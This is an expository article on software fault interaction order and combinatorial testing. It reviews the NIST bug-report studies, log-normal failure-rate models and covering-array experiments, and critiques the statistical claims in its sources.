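This is the Goel-Okumoto curve, with 1/v^t as the failure rate of each fault. Adding the curves for all orders models a program whose faults have different failure rates, depending on how many conditions they need. The factor (1 − 1/v^t)^T is also the expected share of t-way combinations that have not yet appeared in any test, so testers can estimate the share of faults they have found from the share of combinations they have covered.

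*Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2014) lists the number of values per variable among the things that can significantly affect how many faults a set of tests detects. Under the formula, a hundred random tests include practically every three-way combination if each variable has two values, about 79 percent if it has four, and just under 10 percent if it has ten. A three-way fault is therefore much harder to find among ten-valued variables than among two-valued ones.

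There is less evidence for the assumption about branches. Kuhn (2016) examined 7,685 expressions from "if" and "while" statements in avionics software, and calls them "one clue" to the pattern in *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*. He writes that faults in untested software seem to be distributed by interaction order in a similar way to how branches are distributed by number of conditions. Testing and use then remove the one-way and two-way faults first, so higher-order faults make up a larger share of those that remain.

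The number of conditions in a single expression is only a rough guide to interaction order. In Kuhn's sketch of the ventilator fault, one statement checks the altitude setting and a second statement inside it checks the flow. Each expression has one condition, but the faulty instructions run only if both conditions hold. Conversely, the expression "pressure below 10 or volume above 300" has two conditions, but either is enough to make it true.

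In an earlier set of slides, Kuhn compared the programs he had fault data for by their number of users, which ranged from tens of testers for a NASA database to hundreds of users for medical devices and hundreds of millions for internet networking software. He asked whether heavier use explained why some programs had a larger share of high-order faults. But these are different programs, and a web server may have had more complicated faults than a medical device from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same program over time to separate the two explanations.

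### Failure rates as products of branch probabilities

In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) also multiply probabilities, but they count branches in the code instead of factors in the input. They assume that each fault sits in a single block of instructions that always run together, that every block is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes a failure in a fixed fraction of its block's runs. A fault's failure rate is then proportional to how often the program runs its block.

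To estimate how often that is, they treat the program as a tree. At each branch a run goes one way or the other, and it reaches a block at depth B only by taking the right direction B times in a row. The block's execution rate is therefore a product:

X = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_B

If both directions were equally likely at every branch, each block at a depth of ten would run once in 1,024 runs. Real branches are often lopsided. For example, a program that checks for a full disk rarely finds one. Bishop and Bloomfield therefore simulated trees in which each branch probability was equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In such a tree, the median block at a depth of ten runs only about once in 16,000 runs, and the rates of blocks at that depth vary widely.

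Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve. If there are enough branches, the logarithm of X is therefore roughly normal, which means that X itself is roughly log-normal. Mullen made the same general argument about software failure rates in 1998. In the simulation, the distribution was visibly lopsided for shallow blocks and came closer to a log-normal as the depth grew.

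The width of a log-normal distribution depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms of the failure rates. If σ is 3, a fault one standard deviation below the median causes failures about 20 times less often than the median fault, and the middle 95 percent of faults cover a range of roughly 130,000 to one. If σ is 2.4, the range is about 12,000 to one. The failure rates in the satellite program of Nagel and colleagues differed by a factor of more than 100,000, a spread that such a distribution could plausibly produce.

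For branch probabilities that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each branch adds exactly 1 to the variance of the logarithm, so:

σ = √B

Bishop and Bloomfield give σ as 0.84√B, but the constant looks like an arithmetic slip. They estimated σ from the height of the peak in their simulation, which was 0.916/√B for each factor of ten in the rate. They seem to have multiplied by 0.916 when they should have divided by it, which gives a constant of 1.00. The idea still holds, but their predicted values of σ for real programs are about a sixth too low.

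### Checking the branching model against a real program

Bishop and Bloomfield tested their assumptions on PREPRO, a program written for the European Space Agency in just over 10,000 lines of C to compute parameters for antenna arrays. It suits this kind of experiment because experimenters can reinsert its known faults. They ran it on random input files, counted how often each block ran, and compared the results of faulty versions with those of a reference version without the known faults. The reference version crashed on about 1 percent of the test cases. They could not identify the cause and left those cases out.

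The execution rates were close to log-normal, with a σ of 2.5 under one operational profile and 2.4 under another, though a later passage in the paper gives 2.2. Switching profiles changed the rates of individual blocks by as much as a factor of ten but barely changed σ. New users may therefore trigger different faults while the program still has about as many rare ones as before.

The data departed visibly from the curve. More blocks than expected ran exactly once per test, probably because much of the code lies on a central path that every run follows. Some blocks ran between 10 and 100 times per test because of loops and subroutines, which a simple tree does not contain.

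They used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and reported that it "gave a 93% probability" that the rates were log-normal. This misreads the p-value. A p-value of 0.93 means that if the rates were log-normal, 93 percent of samples of that size would show a gap at least as large as the one in the data. The probability that the rates are log-normal also depends on how plausible that was beforehand and how well other distributions would fit. They also estimated the curve's mean and spread from the same data, which pulls the curve towards the data and makes the p-value too high.

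A second test compared the execution rates of blocks containing 28 known faults with the rates of all the blocks that ran. Bishop and Bloomfield describe its result as a 42 percent chance that the two groups came from the same distribution, which is the same mistake. The data are compatible with faults being equally common in frequently and rarely executed code. But with only 28 faults, the test could reject that idea at their chosen significance level only if the two cumulative curves differed somewhere by at least about 23 percentage points. The sample also includes only faults that somebody has found, so the rarest ones are probably missing.

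Contrary to one assumption, the chance that a faulty block causes a failure when it runs varied by a factor of about 100 between faults. If this chance is independent of the execution rate, including it raises σ only from 2.4 to about 2.5, because the variance of its logarithm was 0.69, compared with about 5.8 for the execution rates. Bishop and Bloomfield multiplied the two distributions together and got a predicted spread of failure rates close to the one they observed.

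For larger programs, they relied on Mullen, who had fitted log-normal growth curves to failure data from operating systems, including the IBM data that Adams had collected. He found that these curves fitted better than the alternatives. σ ranged from 2.56 to 3.51 for five IBM products, and was 2.68 and 3.28 for two Stratus systems.

Bishop and Bloomfield compare these values with a version of their model in which a program consists of b separate trees in sequence. If the program has n branches, each tree is about log₂(n/b) branches deep. For an operating system with 100,000 branches, they predict a σ of about 2.7 with 100 trees and 3.4 with one. The corrected constant raises these predictions to 3.2 and 4.1, and matching the measured values then takes between 20 and 1,000 trees. Those numbers of trees are possible, but Bishop and Bloomfield did not know the size or structure of the operating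 systems, so the comparison is a weak test. PREPRO provides a slightly better test. It has about 600 branches, and the corrected formula gives a σ of 2.4 if they form ten trees, the most Bishop and Bloomfield thought likely.

A known σ also improves on the N/(et) limit for a program with N faults. If there were k faults for every factor of e in the failure rate, the program's expected failure rate after T tests would be k/T. A log-normal distribution is most crowded at its peak, where k is N/(√(2π) × σ), so the expected failure rate λ cannot be higher than:

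λ(T) ≤ N / (√(2π) × σ × T)

When σ is 3, the limit is smaller than the older formula, N/(eT), by a factor of 2.8. The older formula gives the smaller limit when σ is below about 1.08.

If σ is √B, the measured values correspond to roughly 6 to 12 branches in a row. This can be consistent with the interaction rule that almost no failures need more than six factors, because a failure can depend on more branches than reported factors. For example, a program may compare the same flow rate with three thresholds in turn, which makes three branches but only one factor. Many branches also go the same way on nearly every run, and an engineer writing up a failure is unlikely to list "the disk was not full" among its causes.

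### Evidence from well-tested systems

If testing removes the simple faults first, failures in thoroughly tested software should tend to involve several unusual conditions. *Toward More Effective Testing for High Assurance Systems* (Hecht, Hecht and Wallace) reports this pattern in a study of failures in the Space Shuttle's avionics software. Engineers had graded the failures from 1 (a threat to safety) to 5. In category 1, rare events were the only identified causes. In the safety-critical and mission-critical categories, most failures from rare events involved more than one, typically two. Reports that mentioned any rare event listed an average of 1.95.

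Rare events were not the main cause of failures in categories 4 and 5. Hecht and colleagues suggest that developers had tested the less critical parts less thoroughly, so faults with ordinary triggers were still there in the final tests. This fits the p^t argument well, but critical code may also differ in kind, because software that manages backup equipment has little to do until something has gone wrong. The average of 1.95 also leaves out any ordinary conditions that had to hold, so it is not an interaction order.

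An experiment sponsored by NASA comes closer to a controlled comparison. Teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program that calculates acceleration from six sensors, some of which may have failed. Each team tested its program until the team was satisfied, and then outside testers simulated further sensor failures. With one failed sensor, the programs failed slightly under 1 percent of tests. With two, they failed more than ten times as often, and with three, they failed most tests.

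The faults that the teams had missed were therefore concentrated in cases with several anomalies. Some of them may be simpler than three-way faults, because a test with three failed sensors also requires a harder calculation and runs more of the error-handling code. Hecht and colleagues make this point and see it as a reason to combine rare conditions in tests.

Hecht and colleagues also report on part of NASA's Deep Space Network, where project staff chose five frequently executed and five rarely executed sections of code. The rare sections handled exceptions, backup equipment, start-up and calibration. Testing had found relatively fewer faults in them, but they were less reliable in operation, even though they ran far less. The frequently executed code failed mostly early in the first year, while Hecht and colleagues thought the rare sections probably still had many faults at the end of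 that year. The tests seem to have covered the rare sections less well, a problem that could easily have gone undetected in PREPRO's 28 faults.

### Rare single values and correlated conditions

The formula p^t assumes that the conditions are independent and equally likely. Even without these assumptions, adding a condition to a fault can never make it cause failures more often, because every run that meets four conditions also meets the first three. But a fault that needs four conditions can easily cause failures more often than an unrelated fault that needs three.

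Testing with random inputs removes faults according to how often they cause failures, so the number of conditions a fault needs matters only to the extent that faults with more conditions cause failures less often. Suppose a booking program has a one-way fault that makes it fail whenever a customer enters 29 February. If the dates customers enter are spread evenly over the calendar, the fault causes a failure once in 1,461 runs and has an even chance of surviving 1,000 tests. Another fault that needs three settings, each on half the time, causes a failure in one run out of eight, and its chance of surviving even 100 tests is less than one in 600,000.

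A few such faults can considerably change the mix of faults that remain after testing. In the example with 100 faults, suppose that six of the 60 one-way faults depend on values that occur once in 10,000 runs instead of once in 10. After 1,000 tests, about 5.4 of the six remain. One-way faults are then the largest group, at 40 percent of the remaining faults, and the average order is 2.6 instead of 3.7. Three-way faults still cause 80 percent of the remaining failures. Finding many one-way faults in a mature program is therefore no reason to conclude that its testers were careless.

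Correlation between conditions can matter even more. The chance that three conditions A, B and C hold together is:

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A hospital device might lose mains power, lose its network connection and switch to its backup battery, each on one run in 1,000. If these events were independent, all three would coincide once in a billion runs. But a power cut causes all three, so a fault that needs them together could occur almost once in 1,000 runs. Shared causes like this might help explain why two rare events so often appeared together in the Space Shuttle reports, though testers could also have produced this pattern by combining events deliberately.

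Conditions can also exclude each other. If a ward uses low flow rates only for infants and a certain alarm setting only for adults, a fault that needs both will stay hidden until someone chooses a wrong setting. Each condition may come up every day, but p^t would greatly overestimate the failure rate because the two rarely occur together.

These probabilities can differ between testing and use. Hecht and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how many branches of a plant-control program were reached by different kinds of test. Uniformly random inputs reached 95 percent of the branches after about 50 cycles. Tests on a simulator of the plant levelled off at about 65 percent, because the simulator could imitate almost any malfunction of the plant but no failure of the computer or its data links. Even a fault that needs only one condition would have survived any number of cycles on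 that simulator if it was in the code that handles a broken data link.

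## How many factors trigger failures in conventional software

The interaction rule is based on reports of real failures, which researchers read to work out how many conditions each failure needed. The number is usually one or two, and almost never more than six. NIST did the original studies between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, nobody had previously looked at how many failures need more than two conditions.

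If the rule is right, even faults that survive long testing have fairly simple triggers. But most of the evidence comes from bug reports, which cover only failures that somebody saw and described.

### The studies behind the rule

Wallace and Kuhn's review covered 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices over 15 years. Only 109 of the recall reports contained enough information to tell how many conditions it took to trigger the failure. In 106 of those, one or two conditions were enough. Two failures needed three conditions, and the failure in the pump with the 31-day fault needed four.

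In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) studied two open-source programs that were still in development, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. They read all 194 browser bug reports marked "Verified, Fixed, Critical" and 171 reports from an older Apache database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 76 percent of the browser failures and 70 percent of the server failures, and no failure required more than six.

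*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examines 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large system at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center for collecting and storing scientific data. No failure needed more than four conditions to trigger it. These reports were probably easier to classify than recall notices because they had separate fields for how staff found each fault and how they resolved it.

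*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) presents these results alongside two others. One covers network protocols in products already in use and comes from a 2006 doctoral thesis by K. Z. Bell, according to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. The other covers faults that researchers deliberately inserted into a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the cumulative percentage of failures at each interaction order.

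| Software | Stage | 1 condition | 2 or fewer | 3 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 6 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | in use | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network protocols | in use | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | development | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | development | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | development | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
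| Collision avoidance (artificial faults) | – | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

These percentages imply that the average failure needed about 1.4 conditions in the medical devices and the NASA system, 2.0 in the browser, 2.1 in the server and 2.4 in the network protocols.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* also reports on 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable. A single condition was enough to trigger 93 percent of them, and two were enough for 99 percent. In the network-protocol data, which also concern security, a single condition was enough for only 17 percent. Because these two collections of security flaws differ so much, the result must depend heavily on which failures people collect, and perhaps on how they count.

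Kuhn, Simos and Kacker (2019), in *Combinatorial Methods for Testing and Analysis of Critical Software and Security Systems*, show curves for five more data sets. Two have labels that refer to the database program MySQL, and the others are labelled Apache2, DSCS and NeoKylin. They state that nobody has seen a failure involving more than six variables. However, they print no percentages or sample sizes for the new sets, so these add less to the evidence than the older ones.

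### Assigning an order to a bug report

An analyst assigns an interaction order by listing the conditions in the description of a failure, removing any that are not necessary for the failure, and counting the rest. A range of values, such as "flow below 2.2 litres per minute", counts as one condition. If a fault has several possible triggers, its order is the number of conditions in the smallest trigger. For example, a fault that causes a failure either when A and B hold together or when C holds alone is a one-way fault, although a user who encountered only the first trigger would report two conditions.

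Even a short report can leave unclear how many conditions trigger a failure. One browser report reads: "Subscribe window is blank until you enter a search term." Kuhn and Reilly counted one condition, opening the window. Another analyst might count two, because entering a search term makes the failure go away.

The count also depends on how the analyst divides the input into factors. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker describe a security flaw in a find-and-replace function that appears when the search text and the replacement text are both one character long, and they treat it as a two-way fault. If a similar flaw appeared only when the search text was a single quotation mark, an analyst who treated the search text as one factor would count one condition, while one who separated its length from its content would count two.

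Some errors inflate the number of conditions recorded as necessary for a failure. People who reported server failures often listed all their configuration settings, many of which may have had nothing to do with the failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say that unclear reports like these led to conservative assumptions, so some failures recorded as needing six conditions may have needed fewer.

Other errors make the count too low. Many browser reports name the function that triggers the failure, which an analyst would count as one condition. If that function sets several values and the fault depends on all of them, the true number is higher. Some server reports identify only a web page that causes the failure when viewed, not which features of the page matter. Short recall notices can also leave out conditions, as the one for the ventilator may have done.

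Nobody seems to have measured how large these errors are. Researchers could give the same reports to several analysts and compare their counts, or remove the reported conditions one at a time and see whether the program still fails. The second check would be more convincing, but it requires a working copy of the old program.

Kuhn and Reilly also noticed that the same condition often appeared in several server reports, while nearly every condition in the browser reports was unique. A low number of conditions per failure helps testers less if each new failure involves a condition that nobody had thought to test.

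### Failures that are missing from the data

Wallace and Kuhn had to leave out 233 of the 342 recalls, or about two thirds. One or two conditions would have been enough to cause 31 percent of all the recalls if every omitted one needed more than two, and 99 percent if none did. The true figure is probably much closer to 99 percent, because a vague notice doesn't necessarily describe a complicated failure. Still, a failure with an obvious single cause is easier to describe in full, so the 109 usable reports may well be simpler than the rest.

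The browser study has a different filter, the status "Verified, Fixed", which a report normally gets only after a programmer has found the fault and somebody has confirmed the repair. This favours failures that people can reproduce at will. A failure that appeared once, under a combination of conditions nobody could reconstruct, would seldom get this status.

Wrong results that look plausible are also likely to go unreported. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) examined failures that users had reported. Only 43 percent produced a crash, an error message or a similar event that monitoring software could intercept. Noticing the others required knowing what the program should have done. These failures don't necessarily involve more conditions, but they probably make up a larger share of all failures than of reported ones.

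Rarity is the hardest of these problems to correct for. Suppose each condition holds independently on one run in ten. A six-way fault then causes a failure once in a million runs, and an eight-way fault once in 100 million. After ten million runs, the six-way fault has almost certainly caused a failure, while the eight-way fault has only about a 10 percent chance of having done so. Even if it has, whoever saw the failure would struggle to reproduce it.

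The absence of high-order failures is still some evidence. If the program had 50 eight-way faults of this kind, about five of them would have caused a failure within those ten million runs, and somebody would probably have diagnosed at least one. The reports are therefore evidence against there being many complicated faults that cause failures at observable rates, but they provide little evidence about rarer faults.

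### Do the remaining faults need more conditions?

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo did not find that failures in finished products need more conditions than failures in programs under development, as we would expect if testing removed simple faults first. One or two conditions were enough to trigger 97 percent of the failures in medical devices, compared with 93 percent in the NASA system, 76 percent in the browser and 70 percent in the server. They also cite Pan's work on operating-system functions from 15 commercial products in use, where trying each input value was enough to trigger more than 80 percent of the errors Pan detected.

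The published figures do not quite support their statement that failures in the development projects were harder to trigger at every level reported. A single condition triggered 68 percent of the NASA failures and 66 percent of the medical device failures, so the NASA failures were slightly easier to trigger by that measure. The difference at two conditions is also weak evidence, because samples of 109 and 329 reports would differ by at least four percentage points about one time in ten even if the true shares were equal. The gap between the medical devices and the two open-source programs is much too large to be due to chance.

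Some famous failures of finished systems also came from one-way faults. In the Ariane 5 disaster, a numerical conversion failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of Ariane 4. On the USS Yorktown, a zero in a database field led to a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship. The Ariane fault could survive years of Ariane 4 flights because those flights would not have produced the velocity that triggered it.

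NIST later added data on network protocols to its list. These protocols were in use, like the medical devices, but their failures needed more conditions on average than those in any of the three development projects. The systems in use therefore include both the simplest set of failures in the table and the most complicated. The development projects also differ widely. The NASA system and the server each had about 100,000 lines of code, but a single condition was enough to trigger 68 percent of the NASA system's failures and 42 percent of the server's.

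Kuhn and Reilly suggest several reasons why failures in medical devices looked simpler than those in the browser and server. The sample of recalls was small, the reports were less complete, and the browser and server may have been larger and more complex than most of the devices. The size of the devices is uncertain, because the 2004 paper puts them at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 lines of code and the 2010 publication at 1,000 to 10,000. Either way, size cannot explain the difference between the NASA system and the server.

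The amount of testing may matter more than whether a product is officially finished. A test version of a popular browser may run far more often and on a wider variety of inputs than a finished device that a few hundred hospitals own. Kuhn and Reilly could not check this because the bug databases did not record how much testing the programs had received.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* offers a comparison in support of the idea that testing leaves the complicated faults behind. It notes that the number of factors behind the NASA failures had about the same distribution as the number in ordinary branch conditions, and suggests that this may be because the NASA software was still in development, while the other data came from software in use. But the same appendix lists the browser and server as development or beta releases. The explanation could still hold if the NASA system had been tested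 less than either of them, but the appendix gives no figures for that.

The mix of faults behind reported failures can also differ from the mix in the program. After 1,000 tests, the next few bug reports for the invented program with 100 faults would come mostly from three-way faults, although more than half of the remaining faults need more than three conditions. Failures reported from products in use could therefore look fairly simple even if testing had shifted the remaining faults towards higher orders as predicted.

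Two other studies provide indirect evidence for the prediction. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues, 2016) compares two classes of fault. Bohrbugs involve only direct factors, such as the program's own inputs, and are often easy to reproduce. Mandelbugs involve at least one indirect factor, such as the timing of events or the state of the operating system, and are generally much harder to reproduce. Ratliff and colleagues found that Mandelbugs tend to involve more factors. If faults that are hard to reproduce also survive testing longer, the average number of factors needed to trigger the remaining faults should rise as testing continues. But their finding follows partly from the definitions, since a Mandelbug must have an indirect factor and usually also needs some input.

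*Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017) examines why developers missed the faults that caused failures in the field. It attributes 30 percent to weak testing and classifies the other 70 percent as hard to reveal before release. The most common reason was too many combinations to try, and only two faults were impossible to test in house. About 79 percent of the failures depended on something in the user's environment, most often files and similar resources, and in 21 percent of cases the operating system. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* reports almost identical figures and probably uses the same data.

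We would expect this if testing leaves behind faults that need unusual combinations of conditions. But a large number of possible combinations doesn't mean that a fault needs many conditions. A two-way fault that needs one particular printer driver and one particular file format is hard to find if there are hundreds of each. The researchers also already knew what each fault was when they judged how hard it would have been to find.

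To test this properly on one system over time, analysts would have to count the conditions that trigger each failure by the same method at every stage, and know how much testing and use took place between stages. They would also have to separate old code from new, because each release can add simple faults that nobody has had a chance to find. In 2002, Kuhn and Reilly asked whether the number of conditions rises as software moves from development to stable use, and whether it continues to rise with later versions, but they could not answer either question with their data. The two MySQL curves in the 2019 slides might come from different stages of the same program, but Kuhn, Simos and Kacker do not explain how the two sets differ.

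Repeating the restore-and-retest experiment of Nagel and colleagues and recording the interaction order of each fault would give cleaner evidence. It would show directly whether the average order of the remaining faults rises, and how much smaller the rise is when some of the one-way faults depend on very rare values.

### Results that suggest higher orders

NASA's Remote Agent was an expert system that planned the operations of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Smith, Feather and Muscettola studied tests of Remote Agent that tried every pair of input values. Kuhn and Reilly report that these tests, together with tests of single values, found 88 percent of the bugs that affected whether the planner could find a correct plan, but only 50 percent of the bugs in the engine interface. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo give the first figure as "over 80%".

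Smith and colleagues did not test combinations of three or more values, so nobody knows how many conditions the missed bugs needed. Some may have depended on a value that was not in the tests, or on the order of events. If all of them needed three or more conditions, two parts of one project would differ about as much as the most different programs in the table. Trying all pairs of values found only 20 percent more bugs than trying each value once, and the researchers suspected that adding more conditions would soon stop finding more bugs.

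The percentage of faults that such tests find can also overestimate the share that are two-way. Every test contains combinations of three or more values, and some of these will trigger a higher-order fault by chance. In one program that Kuhn and colleagues describe in *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, tests covering every five-way combination found all the artificial faults, although some of the faults needed nine conditions to trigger them.

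The most direct challenge to the interaction rule comes from *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020), which used 37 programs from a train control system built by Bombardier Transportation in Sweden. The researchers made 1,368 faulty copies of the programs, each with one small change, such as OR in place of AND, or "greater than or equal to" in place of "greater than". Then they ran tests with every combination of two, three or four input values and checked whether each copy's output differed from the original program's.

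Tests that covered every pair of values found an average of 52 percent of the changes in each program. The average rose to 57 percent for tests that covered every combination of three values, and to 61 percent for every combination of four. Ahmed and colleagues had expected more than 90 percent. They say faults may involve more interacting values than earlier studies suggested, but they do not consider their results conclusive.

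A test might also miss one of these changes for other reasons. Replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" matters only when the two values are equal, so if the chosen test values are never equal, no combination of them will reveal the change. The programs also contain timers, so some changes affect the output only if an input arrives at the right moment. Even the four-way tests didn't run about 12 percent of the branches on average, so they couldn't reveal changes there. Some changes may make no difference on any input. Ahmed and colleagues could not identify these, so they counted them as missed faults.

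Interaction order was probably not the main problem. If it were, roughly 52 percent of the changes would need one or two conditions, 5 percent would need three, 4 percent would need four, and 39 percent would need five or more. That jump to 39 percent would be very strange, because in the bug-report studies the share of failures mostly falls as the number of conditions rises, and at most 4 percent of failures need five or more. More likely, many of the missed changes depended on timing or on values that the tests left out, or had no effect. This is still a serious problem for a tester who hoped that trying every four-way combination would be enough.

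### Whether six is still the maximum

Kacker and Kuhn wrote in 2016 that nobody had reported a failure involving more than six interacting variables. NIST's *Our Research Program* makes a similar claim about "thousands of failure reports", presumably including the 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities. The NIST page on combinatorial methods, last updated in June 2024, makes a slightly weaker claim, that "all or nearly all" failures involve one to six factors. The train-control study does not contradict this, because it did not measure how many conditions were needed to expose any of the missed changes.

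The maximum of six conditions is based on at most seven reports. In Kuhn and Reilly's figures, 0.6 percent of the browser failures needed six conditions, which can only mean one report. The figure for the server is 3.6 percent. Their server percentages are impossible with 171 reports but fit 168 or 84 exactly, so either six or three server reports needed six conditions. The server reports are also the ones that often listed irrelevant settings. If the analysts counted a few of those settings as conditions, the true maximum in these data could be five or even four.

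The number of conditions needed to trigger a failure could also be higher than six in programs that nobody has studied. The medical, browser, server and NASA studies used at most 803 reports between them. If just under 0.4 percent of all failures needed more than six conditions, a random sample of 803 would still have a 5 percent chance of containing none of them. The reports are also not a random sample, since they favour failures that people can reproduce and describe.

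A software fault could require a combination of seven factors to trigger a failure. Of the 7,685 branch expressions in the avionics software that Kuhn examined, 19 contained more than six variables, and one of those contained 19 variables. A mistake in one of these expressions might cause a failure only when all its variables have particular values, though fewer variables could be enough.

A seven-way fault would rarely affect ordinary users if its conditions were independent and each uncommon, but the risk is greater when someone is looking for it. Kuhn, Simos and Kacker note that users are unlikely to choose by accident the rare settings that can lock up a network, but an attacker may search for them. An attacker who controls all seven inputs can trigger a seven-way fault on every run.

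## Covering arrays and what combinatorial tests can show

If nearly all failures each involve only a few factors, testers can find most faults without trying most inputs, as long as their tests contain every small combination of values. A covering array is a table of such tests, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. In any t columns, every possible combination of values appears in at least one row. If t is 2, the array contains every pair of values, and running it is called pairwise testing.

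Statisticians already had a stricter design, the orthogonal array, in which every combination appears equally often. Orthogonal arrays do not exist for every set of factors, and Kuhn and colleagues note that a covering array never needs to be larger than an orthogonal one. Equal repetition helps when averaging noisy measurements, but it is less useful for testing software, because a program that fails on a certain combination usually fails the first time.

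### Measuring coverage

The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all possible combinations of t values that appear in those tests. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has four on-off settings, a, b, c and d. Their four tests, written in that order with 1 for on and 0 for off, are 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111.

Calculating two-way coverage involves noting, for each pair of settings, which of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 appear in at least one test.

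| Settings | Combinations in the tests | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| a and c | 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| a and d | 00, 01, 11 | 10 |
| b and c | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| b and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |
| c and d | 00, 01, 10, 11 | none |

The tests contain 19 of the 24 combinations, so their two-way coverage is 79 percent. The settings b and c have the same value in every test, so the tests would miss a fault that needs b on and c off. Adding the tests 1100 and 1010 covers all five missing combinations. A tester who started again could cover all 24 with five tests, one with everything off and four with exactly one setting off.

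Testers don't count combinations that are impossible in practice. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One browser cannot use the local network under Linux, which leaves 34 of the 36 configurations. Nine tests can cover every pair of values without using an excluded configuration. Nine is the minimum because there are nine pairs of operating system and browser, and each test covers only one of them.

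### How the number of tests grows

With n factors of v values each, the number of t-way combinations is v^t × C(n,t), where C(n,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. Ten on-off settings have 120 sets of three with eight combinations each, for a total of 960. Each test covers 120 of these. Eight tests would be enough if they never repeated a combination, and an array of 13 tests is known to cover all 960. Testing every combination of all ten settings would take 1,024 tests.

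According to NIST, the number of tests in a t-way covering array is proportional to v^t × log n, where n is the number of factors and v is the number of values each factor can take. The formula includes v^t because any t factors have v^t combinations of values, and a test can contain only one of them.

The logarithm is easiest to see with random tests. If all values are equally likely, a random test misses a given combination with probability 1 − 1/v^t. After N tests, the expected number of missing combinations is:

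C(n,t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N

Once this number drops below one, some set of N tests must miss nothing, because the average could not be below one if every set missed at least one combination. Each extra test multiplies the expected number by the same fraction, while extra factors increase C(n,t) no faster than n^t. The number of tests needed is therefore at most about:

N = t × v^t × ln(nv)

Doubling the number of factors adds a fixed number of tests to this limit, however many factors there were before.

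NIST often uses the example of a panel of 34 on-off switches. The panel has 2^34 possible settings, or about 17 billion, but 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four. The formula for missing combinations guarantees only that arrays of 81 and 210 tests exist, so algorithms that choose each test carefully need far fewer tests than random selection.

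Raising t greatly increases the number of tests needed. Kuhn and colleagues list nine configuration options for an Android phone, with three to five values each and 172,800 configurations in total. Covering all pairs of values takes 29 configurations, all triples 137, and all sets of four 625. Covering all sets of six takes 9,168, over 5 percent of the total.

Adding values to a factor also increases the number of tests needed. NIST recommends keeping each factor below about ten values but sees no problem with hundreds of factors, and has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors. A tester working with a continuous quantity such as temperature therefore has to pick a few values to represent the rest.

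### Browser events and network deadlocks

NIST had an unusually good opportunity to compare covering arrays with exhaustive tests because it had written an exhaustive set for the Document Object Model, a standard for how programs represent and interact with the objects in a web browser. The 36,626 tests included every combination of the values NIST had chosen for each of 35 kinds of event, such as mouse clicks and key presses. Nine kinds of mouse and wheel event, with 14 or 15 factors each, accounted for 97 percent of the tests.

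Kuhn and colleagues report what happened when covering arrays replaced the full set:

| Combinations covered | Tests | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 702 | 202 | 27 |
| 3-way | 1,342 | 786 | 27 |
| 4-way | 1,818 | 437 | 72 |
| 5-way | 2,742 | 908 | 72 |
| 6-way | 4,227 | 1,803 | 72 |

The four-way tests found all 72 failures with less than 5 percent of the original number of tests. Pairwise tests found only 27, and the 640 tests added to cover all triples found no more. A tester who stopped there because the added tests had found nothing new would have missed 45 failures, which could have come from a few faults or many.

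The passes and failures add up to much less than the number of tests. For the four-way array, they account for 509 of the 1,818 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other 1,309. If those tests never ran, the testing covered far fewer combinations than a four-way array is meant to cover, although it still exposed every failure.

A comparison with exhaustive tests also doesn't show whether the same number of random tests would have done as well. NIST examined this in an experiment with Simured, a network simulator with about 5,000 lines of code, 14 factors and about 31 million possible configurations. The aim was to find configurations that cause a deadlock, where parts of the network wait for each other indefinitely. The researchers ran each array and random sets of the same size at five levels of network traffic. The table gives the lowest and highest number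 of deadlocks across those levels.

| Combinations covered | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Average found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 28 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 3-way | 161 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 4-way | 752 | 14 | 10.1 to 13.3 |

Random tests found more deadlocks than the pairwise array at every level of traffic. In the comparison at 161 tests, random tests found more at two levels and the same number at the other three. Only the four-way array, with 752 tests, found more deadlocks than random tests at every level. That result is fairly weak evidence for the array, because a single random set of 752 tests would often find three or four deadlocks more or fewer than the average.

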